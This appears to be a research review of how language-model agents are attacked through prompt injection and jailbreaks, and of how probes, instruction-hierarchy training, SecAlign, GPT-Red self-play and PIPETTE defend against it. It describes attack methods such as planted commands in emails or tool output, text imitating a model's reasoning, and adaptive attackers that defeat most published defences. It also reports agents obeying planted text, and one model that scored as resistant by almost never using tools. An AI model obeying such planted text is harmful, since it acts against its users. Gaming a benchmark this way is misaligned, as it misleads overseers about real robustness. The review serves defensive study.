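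Dong and colleagues also looked for recognition that does not appear in the written reasoning. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small, separate classifier trained to predict something from these numbers. Their probe used a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state just before the model responded to predict whether the latest tool result contained planted text. The correct label was the same whether or not the model then obeyed that text.

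They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random case with planted text above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They tested the probe on attacks, tasks and developer instructions that were absent from its training. In the table, the ASR is the share of runs in which the model read planted text and the attack succeeded. The task completion figures come from the same runs.

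| Model | Parameters | Probe's AUROC | ASR | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 0.98 | 3.0% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.98 | 24.1% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 0.93 | 13.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 billion | 0.98 | 15.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 0.94 | 12.3% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.95 | 2.8% | 91.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 0.95 | 0.4% | 86.6% |
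| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 0.98 | 1.5% | 87.7% |

Differences in the internal signal that the probe detects do not explain the differences in resistance, because the probe worked slightly better on Qwen3-8B, the most vulnerable model, than on GLM-5.2, the least vulnerable. Kimi-K3 ran only part of the benchmark, so its attack success rate is not strictly comparable with those of the other models. Qwen3.5-2B's low attack success rate may partly reflect its weakness as an agent, since it completed the fewest tasks.

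The signal also appears before assistant training. Probes on the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.964 and 0.945. Pretraining therefore seems to provide the information needed to detect these attacks, while later training determines whether the model uses it.

If so, prompting a model to use the signal should make it more resistant. Dong and colleagues tested this. Whenever the probe detected planted text, they inserted a short reminder at the start of the model's reasoning to do only the user's task. They compared this with a standing rule in the developer's prompt, using the hardest attack settings.

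| Model | ASR without a defence | ASR with a rule in the prompt | ASR with inserted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 31.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

The rule alone protected the largest model almost completely but helped the 9-billion-parameter model much less. This fits the view that more capable models make better use of a rule. With the inserted reasoning, however, the 9-billion-parameter model was almost as resistant as the largest, though its completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 93.8% to 88.2%. The attackers did not adapt to the defence, so these results probably overstate the models' resistance.

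The model did not always act on its explicit reasoning. In further tests on Qwen3-8B, 108 of 4,260 attacks succeeded after the passage had appeared. In one, the model correctly worked out which restaurant to recommend, then sent an email the user had not requested.

### Where recognition begins to affect action

*Readable Before Actionable*, an October 2026 study, looked for the point in a network where recognition begins to affect behaviour. Its probe predicts whether a piece of text is an instruction the model should follow or data it should process, a distinction the paper calls source role. The probe does not detect attacks as such.

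The researchers wrote pairs of prompts containing the same command. One prompt asked the model to carry out the command, and the other asked it to summarise a note that contained it. Some prompts put the command in quotation marks. In the strictest test, the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and the command's role after training the probe, so a probe that relied only on quotation marks would fail. The probe's AUROC was still 0.924 for Qwen-2.5 7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1 8B. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508, no better than guessing.

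They then tested when changing this signal changes what the model does. They ran one prompt that called for a weather tool and another that called for a calculator. At a chosen layer, they copied part of the hidden state from the weather run into the calculator run and checked whether the model switched tools. The change was

*h*′ = *h* + *P*(*h*_D − *h*),

where *h* is the hidden state in the calculator run, *h*_D is the one in the weather run, and *P* keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the role direction. This direction runs from the average hidden state for data to the average for instructions.

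In Qwen-2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the change never switched the tool at layers 8, 12 or 16, but it did so 82% of the time at layer 18 and 98% of the time at layer 22. Copying everything except the role direction switched the tool at most 7% of the time. The probe could already detect role at earlier layers, which suggests that the network represents role before that representation strongly affects the choice of tool. This all happens before the model writes its next token, so "before" refers to earlier layers of the network, not earlier steps in its written reasoning.

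The paper acknowledges a weakness in the experiment. Both prompts contain a genuine user request, so they differ in which tool they call for, not in source role. The result shows that late layers are sensitive to changes along this direction, but not that the model switched tools because its representation of which text to obey had changed.

Tests on AgentDojo suggest that role only partly determines whether an attack succeeds. At layer 20, copying the whole hidden state from a run in which the attack had succeeded into one that had resisted it raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 65.4%, compared with 5.6% for a random change. But the whole state contains much more than role. Weakening only the role direction during messaging tasks barely changed the ASR, from 34.6% to 33.8%. Weakening a direction that separated successful from failed attacks on those tasks lowered it to 21.2%.

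The second direction did not provide general resistance either. Directions learned from one source of text, such as messages, had much less effect on attacks from another, such as the model's stored memory. In Llama-3.1 8B, an edit that worked on fixed attacks gave no protection against adaptive ones, whose success rate was 26.3% before the edit and 27.4% after.

### Recognition and resistance across model sizes

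The same study compared six models on a simpler set of prompts. The last column gives the first layer at which a probe made no mistakes on new wordings. This test is easier than the one with reversed quotation marks, so a perfect score does not mean the model recognises every attack.

| Model | Accuracy without an attack | ASR per prompt | First layer with a perfect probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 75% | 32.1% | 2 of 24 |
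| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% | 8 of 28 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 100% | 37.1% | 4 of 36 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 47.0% | 4 of 28 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 100% | 42.5% | 8 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 27.1% | 4 of 32 |

Vulnerability mostly rose with size up to 7 billion parameters, and the fall at 14 billion is weak evidence that the trend reverses. A difference of 4.5 points could be chance with only a few hundred prompts, and the researchers stored the largest model's parameters at lower precision to fit it on their hardware.

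The difference between families is clearer. Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B are about the same size and made no mistakes without an attack, but attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time against Llama and 47.0% against Qwen. *Readable Before Actionable* suggests that their training recipes or prompt formats may be responsible. Both models have a readable role signal by layer 4, so having one early does not explain the gap. The 0.5-billion-parameter model has one by layer 2. A small model can therefore represent the difference between instructions and data without reliably acting on it.

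### What a probe can prove

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information a simple classifier can use to make a distinction, but not that the model uses that information. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples of the distinction, while the model's own training may never have required it to learn the same thing.

The information may also come mostly from the text itself. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read records of other models' runs, and its probe detected planted text about as well as the probes trained on those models. This is useful for building a monitor, but it means a good probe score is weak evidence of how models differ.

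A probe does not show what a model understands. Dong and colleagues compared the probes' scores with how strongly each model agreed with 128 statements about its situation. The statement that there was a risk of prompt injection was not the best match to the scores for any of the eight models. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. Such a directive can be harmless, so a probe trained to find attacks may be detecting something broader.

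The probe on the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 0.98, but the model's agreement with the most informative statement predicted planted text with an AUROC of only 0.75. For the seven larger models, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. The small model may be less able to use the signal that the probe detects, or this way of questioning a model may work badly at that size.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models often fail even to recognise an attack. Chat systems tag each part of the input as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. The researchers trained probes on identical web text inside different tags, so that only the tags differed. They then applied the probes to a conversation tagged entirely as user text. The probes still assigned passages written in the style of the model's reasoning an average probability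 of 85% of being reasoning.

This confusion predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Ye and colleagues conclude that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, and that current defences mostly teach them to recognise familiar attacks.

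These findings are compatible with those of Dong and colleagues. A model's hidden state may contain evidence that a web page includes a command, yet represent that command as the user's. An outside classifier could then detect the attack even though the model has misjudged whose command it is. Because the model's recognition is incomplete in such a case, saying that it knew about the attack but failed to act would overstate what it knew.

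### Refusal can be separated from ability

Studies of harmful requests suggest a similar gap between recognition and action. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe applied halfway through the model's processing of a prompt identified harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946, but changing one later step could still switch the response between safe and unsafe. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) likewise finds that recognising harm and refusing to help are separable inside models.

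Light further training can remove a model's refusals while its benchmark scores stay about the same. This suggests that refusal is a disposition, because if it followed automatically from understanding a request, removing it should also damage that understanding.

But this shows only that ability is not enough to make a model refuse. A model must still understand what a request is for before it can refuse it for the right reason, and that is harder when the request is disguised. A model trained to refuse may therefore need considerable ability to know when to do so.

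The same uncertainty applies to planted instructions. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite planted text until it succeeded against Qwen3-8B, and their probe still detected the successful versions with an AUROC of 0.999. This suggests that, even under an adaptive attack, the model recognised the planted text but failed to resist it. However, the rewrites did not have to be subtle or leave the user's task intact, so they may have been easy to detect.

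A subtle attack might contain no obvious command. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier, and an attacker has sent a forged email saying that the supplier has changed banks. The agent needs payment details from somewhere, so it can't do its job if it ignores everything in the inbox. To avoid paying the attacker, it has to notice that the sender's address is slightly wrong or that the change contradicts an earlier contract. Training can make the agent more inclined to check, but finding the discrepancy also depends on how well it can read and reason.

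## Training frontier models to resist prompt injection

Developers now train models directly to ignore instructions that lack authority, and several have compared the same model with and without that training.

### Teaching a model whose instructions prevail

The instruction hierarchy is a ranking that models are trained to follow when instructions conflict. The system's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's, and third-party content last. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow an early version without a separate developer level.

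The researchers needed training examples of compatible instructions as well as conflicting ones, because a model that ignored every lower-priority instruction would be useless. To make the compatible examples, they split a single request into parts and placed the parts at different priority levels. For example, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into separate instructions about the poem, the language and the length. The model learned to write the poem it would have written if the whole request had come from the top level.

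When instructions conflicted, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. For tasks such as summarising, the researchers produced these answers by telling a model to treat any commands in the text as data. They discarded answers where the planted command still worked, then trained on the rest with that instruction removed. For web browsing, they treated every instruction on a page as one to ignore.

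The comparison model had similar further training but no hierarchy examples. The two models scored about the same on general benchmarks, yet the hierarchy examples improved robustness by up to 63%. Robustness also improved by up to 34% on attacks the researchers deliberately left out of training, such as jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Merely describing the hierarchy in the system message helped much less. This is good evidence that training can create resistance without adding general ability, although most of the attacks were fixed in advance. The trained model also became more likely to refuse harmless questions about its system message and harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

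### Rewarding the right priority

OpenAI has since moved to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for how it responds instead of giving it responses to copy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a process of elimination. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, counting down from the top. Then

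*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

If the developer requires a certain data format and the user asks for Spanish, the model can do both. If the user asks for plain prose instead, it can't do both, so it keeps the developer's format. Read literally, the rule would also let the model follow any instruction in a web page that doesn't conflict with a higher-priority one, such as a request to recommend a product. A developer who doesn't want that needs a further rule about who may give instructions.

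The training tasks, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, are deliberately easy, so a failure probably means that the model got the priorities wrong rather than that it lacked the skill. A short program scores each response, so there is no judge model to fool. During training, an attacking model without safety guardrails writes the conflicting message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it within a fixed number of tries.

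The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini this way and compared it with the original.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness on OpenAI's fixed set of agent injections | 44% | 100% |
| Tasks on which adaptive human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 83% | 83% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 93% | 94% |
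| Win rate against OpenAI's o1 in chat | 71% | 66% |

The human result is the most convincing because the 127 attackers could revise their attempts and earned bounties for success. They made more attempts per task against the trained model, averaging 52 compared with 33, and still succeeded less often. However, when the researchers froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and kept rising.

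Some of the training tasks look like attacks but are harmless, and the model gets no reward for refusing them. Training without these tasks made average robustness slightly higher, at 95.7%. But the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

### A separate channel for untrusted text

*Meta SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete recipe for training models to resist indirect prompt injection, and was released with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained this way. The recipe adds a part to the prompt, called "input", for untrusted text such as emails and web pages. Software searches this text for the markers that separate parts of a prompt and removes them, so that an attacker can't end the input part early and add text that appears to come from the user.

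The model then has to learn to treat the input part as data. The researchers took 19,157 examples from a public dataset, each with an instruction and some text to apply it to, and planted an unrelated instruction from another example in the text. In one case, the user asks for a recipe for an omelette and the input also asks about the origins of yoga. The preferred response gives the recipe, and the rejected response answers the question about yoga. Training minimises

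−log σ(β log[π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*)]),

where *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ the preferred response and *y*₂ the rejected one. π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β is 0.1, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the recipe becomes 10 times as likely and the yoga answer a thousandth as likely, the loss falls to 0.34. It also falls to 0.34 if the recipe becomes no more likely but the yoga answer becomes a ten-thousandth as likely. A model can therefore lower the loss by avoiding the hijacked response, even if it gets no better at giving the right one. A related method, in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), also trains on pairs of responses but produces both by running a program for each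 instruction.

The 70-billion-parameter model's performance on ordinary tasks depended heavily on where the researchers planted the instruction. When they always put it at the end of the text, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's, and sometimes returned nothing. It completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84.5% when the planted instruction came first about half the time. Judged by ASR alone, the less useful model would have looked better, with 0% against 1.9%.

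Training on the model's own responses also helped. On SEP, a benchmark of general instructions with planted commands, the attack success rate was 6.4% after training on the model's own responses and 40.4% after training on GPT-5's. The researchers attribute this to another model's responses being so unlike what the trained model would write that training focuses too much on changing its style.

The next table gives their main results for the 70-billion-parameter model. SEP counts an attack as successful if any of six versions works.

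| Test | Original Llama | After training |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 91.3% | 89.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary web tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| ASR, general instructions (SEP) | 99.7% | 6.4% |
| ASR, tool use (InjecAgent) | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| ASR, tool use (AgentDojo) | 14.7% | 1.9% |
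| Agent diverted at any point (WASP) | 20.2% | 1.2% |

The training examples contained no tool use or web browsing, so the model seems to have learned something general about the input part. It lost little ability on most tests. On AgentDojo it completed far more ordinary tasks than the original model, which completed 59.8%. The researchers could not explain this improvement and did not see it in other models.

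A developer can also adjust the resistance after training. The training leaves the original weights *W* alone and adds a correction to them:

new weights = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*,

where *B* and *A* are small trained matrices, *r* is their rank and α sets the strength of the correction. As α rises from zero to its trained value, the ASR drops steeply while utility barely changes. That would be hard to explain if resistance simply came with general ability.

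Unlike most studies of inverse scaling, Chen and colleagues' experiments applied the same training against injection to models of different strength, namely Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and the stronger Llama 3.3 70B. Stronger models were more vulnerable before the training, but afterwards all three were about equally resistant to fixed attacks. GCG, an attack that uses a model's internal calculations, succeeded 20.7% of the time against the trained 8-billion-parameter model and 47.3% of the time against the trained Llama 3.3 70B. Greater size therefore brought no advantage after this training, though Meta may have trained the two starting models differently.

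### How trained defences fail

Low success rates for fixed attacks are weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who keeps trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their automated attackers proposed a piece of text, scored how well it worked and used the score to improve the next attempt. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

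The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ, an earlier defence that also marks untrusted text, failed in every case tested, and so did Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks. Attack success rates against defences that rely on wording in the prompt rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Three of the four separate detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

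The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together beat the defences every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A failed automated attack therefore doesn't show that a defence is secure.

These numbers come from tests with very determined attackers. The researchers did not tightly limit the attackers' computing power, gave some of them access to a model's internal workings, and did not try to measure how much extra effort each defence required of them. A defence that fails in these tests may still stop casual attackers. But the results show that Meta SecAlign's training had not made the model ignore planted instructions in general.

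Nasr and colleagues point out that, in earlier work on image recognition, training on a fixed collection of attacks failed against new ones. Training that searched for new attacks as the model changed did produce robustness, at least to the kinds of attack in the search. IH-Challenge uses a modest version of this search, with an attacker that adapts to the defender but doesn't learn from one task to the next.

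### GPT-Red, step by step

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger version in which the attacker learns too. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model and a varied group of defending models together, a method called self-play. Each round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
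2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually the result of a tool call, and gives the attacker a goal. The attacker can edit only that spot, such as one email or one region of a web page.
3. The attacker drafts text, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises. It then submits a final version, and the program discards the earlier tries.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for example by changing the format of a tool's output. An invalid attack earns nothing.
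5. The program inserts a valid attack and lets the defender carry on from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one if it resisted the attack and completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The separate rewards matter because the defender has to complete the user's task as well as resist the attack. If it won whenever the attacker lost, it could win every round by doing nothing. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and the attacker has planted text telling the agent to add a calendar entry. The attacker wins if the defender adds the entry, and the defender wins if it ignores the planted text and writes the summary. If the defender stops work as soon as it sees something suspicious, neither earns a reward.

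Training the attacker against a single defender worked poorly because the attacker settled on one narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, each robust to different attacks, it had to look for each one's weaknesses. Its attacks began as crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and later included text that imitated the defender's reasoning. Ye and colleagues, whose work on role confusion explains why such text can fool a model, independently found the same kind of attack.

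OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute on it as on the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that in a test on a copy of the Gray Swan competition's scenarios, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human participants.

### One defender, three attackers

The most useful experiment for separating training from capability is a smaller one. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model on the IH-Challenge tasks against three kinds of attacker:

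- a frozen model that wrote attacks from a prompt
- a frozen model that could also test its attacks on the defender and revise them
- a model that learned through self-play

They then measured the defender's robustness to direct injections that it had not trained on. The defender improved fastest, and ended up most robust, when it trained against the attacker that learned.

The defender's size and starting ability were the same each time, so neither can explain the difference, but the quality of the attacks it practised on changed. This supports the view that resistance depends heavily on training, and it shows that two developers could both use "adversarial training" on the same model and get different results. Self-play also takes extra compute to train the attacker, which may account for some of its advantage. The comparison covers only direct injection, whereas agents mostly face indirect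 injection.

### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. To test whether the model could resist attacks it hadn't been trained on, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all tasks in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in every test, and up to 89% in the test where it did best. Some of its apparent failures were due to scoring errors.

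Success rates elsewhere were much lower. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded in the copied competition scenarios, where it could test and revise its attacks. The original human attacks from that competition all failed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. These rates are per attempt, and Sol failed far more often on the Gray Swan benchmark described earlier when attackers had 15 tries.

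OpenAI also tested general capabilities and needless refusals, and found normal capabilities unaffected. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-5.6 is robust only because it does less. It also fits the other experiments, in which training changed resistance a lot but barely changed benchmark scores.

The improvement from one release to the next doesn't measure the effect of GPT-Red alone. For example, robustness to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6, but the later model is also more capable, and OpenAI changed many other parts of its training in between. There is also no clean baseline, because OpenAI had been using earlier versions of GPT-Red for several releases, since GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

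The test may also favour the newest model. GPT-Red learned by attacking models up to GPT-5.5, so its attacks may work better on those models than on one it never practised on. To measure how training on GPT-Red's attacks affects resistance, OpenAI would have to train a second GPT-5.6 without them and test both versions with a different attacker.

### When more attacks teach less

A larger collection of successful attacks doesn't necessarily make better training data. In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on a larger collection had left agents easier to hijack. In the underlying study, *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks,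 while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

The researchers then trained agents on each collection and tested them on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks, two of which adapted to the agent. The table gives the ASR for whichever of the three attacks succeeded most often. The last column is for attacks from PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
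|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, example responses | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, example responses | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four cases, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the agent trained on the smaller one. This does not mean it was easier to hijack than an untrained agent. The gap between the two older attackers is large only in the first row, at 19 hijacked tasks compared with 11. In the other rows, the gap is one or two tasks out of 40 and could be chance. Zorz adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates overstate how often an ordinary task would go wrong.

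The likely cause is repetition, because an attacker that finds a working trick gets the most reward by using it on every task. Both older attackers have safeguards meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing. An agent that trains on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack works and built a list of basic strategies from the descriptions. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from an unrelated collection. As RL-Hammer gathered more attacks on Qwen3-4B, its score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's levelled off or fell. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. It gives its attacker an additional reward of

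success × (1 − how well known strategies explain the attack),

where success is 1 or 0. A working attack that known strategies explain almost completely, with a score of 0.9, earns 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. A new idea that fails earns nothing. PIPETTE's attacks gave the most robust agents in every row of the table, but its collections were also the largest, so the experiment doesn't separate variety from quantity completely.

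The full PIPETTE system also changes how the agent trains. Before acting, the agent checks whether the latest tool output tries to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The planted text is identified during training, so the program can compare how likely the agent would be to write each word if told to ignore that text and if told to obey it. The program rewards words that are more likely under the instruction to ignore the text and penalizes those that are more likely under the instruction to obey it.

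The next table shows the result under the stronger of two adaptive searches.

| Model | ASR before PIPETTE | ASR after PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The smallest of the three models was the least vulnerable before this training, though it was also the weakest agent. GPT-OSS-20B was the most vulnerable even though OpenAI had trained it on the instruction hierarchy, so such training does not guarantee resistance. The results after PIPETTE are encouraging but need a harder test. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters and no instructions aimed at PIPETTE. The same search succeeded only 12.5% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign model, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against Meta SecAlign.

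### False resistance

Some of the low attack success rates in the PIPETTE study came with a large drop in performance on ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1 8B completed 40.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training, but only 15.5% after training on example responses with RL-Hammer's attacks. An agent this limited also has fewer capabilities for an attacker to exploit.

Preference training on its own responses raised Mistral Nemo's measured resistance to prompt injection by 82 percentage points, but the model also almost stopped using tools. On 89 prompts that contained no attack, it called a tool on 65 before the training and on only one afterwards. The test counted an attack as successful when the model called the attacker's tool, so a model that never called any tool got a perfect score. The same method raised Llama-3.1 8B's resistance from 22.2% to 84.4%, and this gain was mostly real, since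 the trained model called the tool that the user's task required in 73 of the 90 cases where it resisted.

A model can also finish the task but lose something the user needed. Suppose a user wants meeting notes translated, and one line of the notes is an instruction to reply only with the word "approved". The model might obey the line, translate it like the rest or leave it out. Leaving it out stops the attack but makes the translation incomplete. Most benchmarks give the same score for translating the line as for leaving it out.

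*SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model treats planted text as data, drops it or obeys it. In each of its 1,168 examples, the planted text contains something the task needs. For example, when the task is to list every university in a document, the planted text is a question that mentions another university. A model that treats the question as data adds that university to the list, one that drops the question leaves the university out, and one that obeys answers the question. Security is the share of cases in which the model did not obey the planted text, and fidelity is the share in which it did not drop it.

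| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B with Defensive Tokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |

SecAlign and Defensive Tokens, another published defence, look almost equally secure, but they often lead the model to handle planted text differently. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama obeyed the planted text in 574 examples. With SecAlign, it treated the text as data in 54% of these and dropped it in 37%. With Defensive Tokens, it treated the text as data in 27% and dropped it in 60%. So a good part of the resistance measured in earlier tests of these defences may have come from dropping the text.

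More reasoning doesn't solve this. Across seven commercial models, raising reasoning effort from none to high increased average security from 70.5% to 83.1%, but fidelity fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.6%. At high effort, GPT-5.4 reached 91.4% security and 83.8% fidelity. GPT-Red's rewards penalise a defender for giving up on its task, but a defender could still drop a suspicious sentence without penalty if the task's scoring doesn't check for it.

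Training can reduce the loss of fidelity if it rewards models for treating embedded instructions as data. Hermon and colleagues gave the SecAlign version of Llama-3.1 8B further preference training that ranked treating such text as data above dropping it, and dropping it above obeying it. On an editing task outside the training, fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, while security stayed at about 99%. They tried this on only one model. Some users may also prefer deletion, since dropping a suspicious sentence does little harm when an agent is making payments, although it would be a failure in translation.

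## Capability and training recipe compared across deployed models

Experiments on single models show that training can change resistance, but they don't show how much general capability matters among the models people use. Researchers have tested this by attacking many released models and checking whether those with higher benchmark scores resist better. Capability predicted resistance well in a large study of jailbreaks, but poorly in two public competitions and a benchmark of agents.

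### Jailbreaks and the capability gap

The strongest evidence that capability matters comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models. The 22 attackers were all open models, while the 29 targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Each attacker tried to make its target answer 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The attacker used published methods that imitate human persuasion, such as role-play and emotional appeals. An attack on a request counted as successful if any of up to 25 tries worked, and each attacker-target pair's result is from its most successful method.

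Safety-trained models usually refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers first fine-tuned the attacker models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. The attackers' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, changed by at most four points. This is further evidence that refusal is a disposition, although the attackers' scores for following precise instructions fell by up to 18 points.

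More capable attackers, as measured by MMLU-Pro score, succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to attack. A target's vulnerability here is the highest success rate that any attacker achieved against it. Vulnerability fell slowly as the target's score approached 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly above that. The fitted curve accounts for 83% of the variation in vulnerability (R² = 0.83), but the fit excludes four models that were much more robust than their scores would predict.

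### One pair worked through

The study also predicts the success rate for each pair from the gap between the two models' MMLU-Pro scores. It first converts each score with

logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)),

which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* is the target's, the gap and the predicted ASR are given by

δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*) and logit(ASR) = *k*δ + *b*.

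Here *k* is how much the gap matters, and *b* is how vulnerable the target is to an attacker with the same score. The researchers fitted both separately for each target.

Suppose Vicuna-7B, which scores 21%, attacks Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 45%. The gap is −1.325 − (−0.201) = −1.124. For this target, *k* is 2.15 and *b* is 2.80, so logit(ASR) is 2.15 × (−1.124) + 2.80 = 0.38. This converts to an ASR of about 59%, so the attacker should succeed on more than half of the requests within 25 tries, even though it is much less capable than its target.

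The next table shows the same calculation for three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two attackers. The rates are predicted from the fitted lines, not measured.

| Target | MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR, weak attacker (Vicuna-7B) | Predicted ASR, strong attacker (Qwen2.5-32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16% | 84% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 59% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63% | 27% | 93% |

The largest model looks far more resistant than the smallest against the weak attacker, but all three models fail on almost every request against the strong one. Greater capability therefore protects these models mainly from attackers less capable than themselves.

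### Four models that did not fit

The four models left out of the fit are the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, all from Meta. Other developers built Vicuna-13B from the same Llama 2 base as Llama-2-13B, and the two models score 27% and 26% on MMLU-Pro. The fitted lines predict that Qwen2.5-32B would succeed on 87% of requests against Vicuna-13B but only about 10% against Llama-2-13B. The 10% figure is rough because the line for Llama-2-13B fits its data poorly, but the gap is far too large for one point of MMLU-Pro to explain. The two models differ mainly in what their developers did after pretraining.

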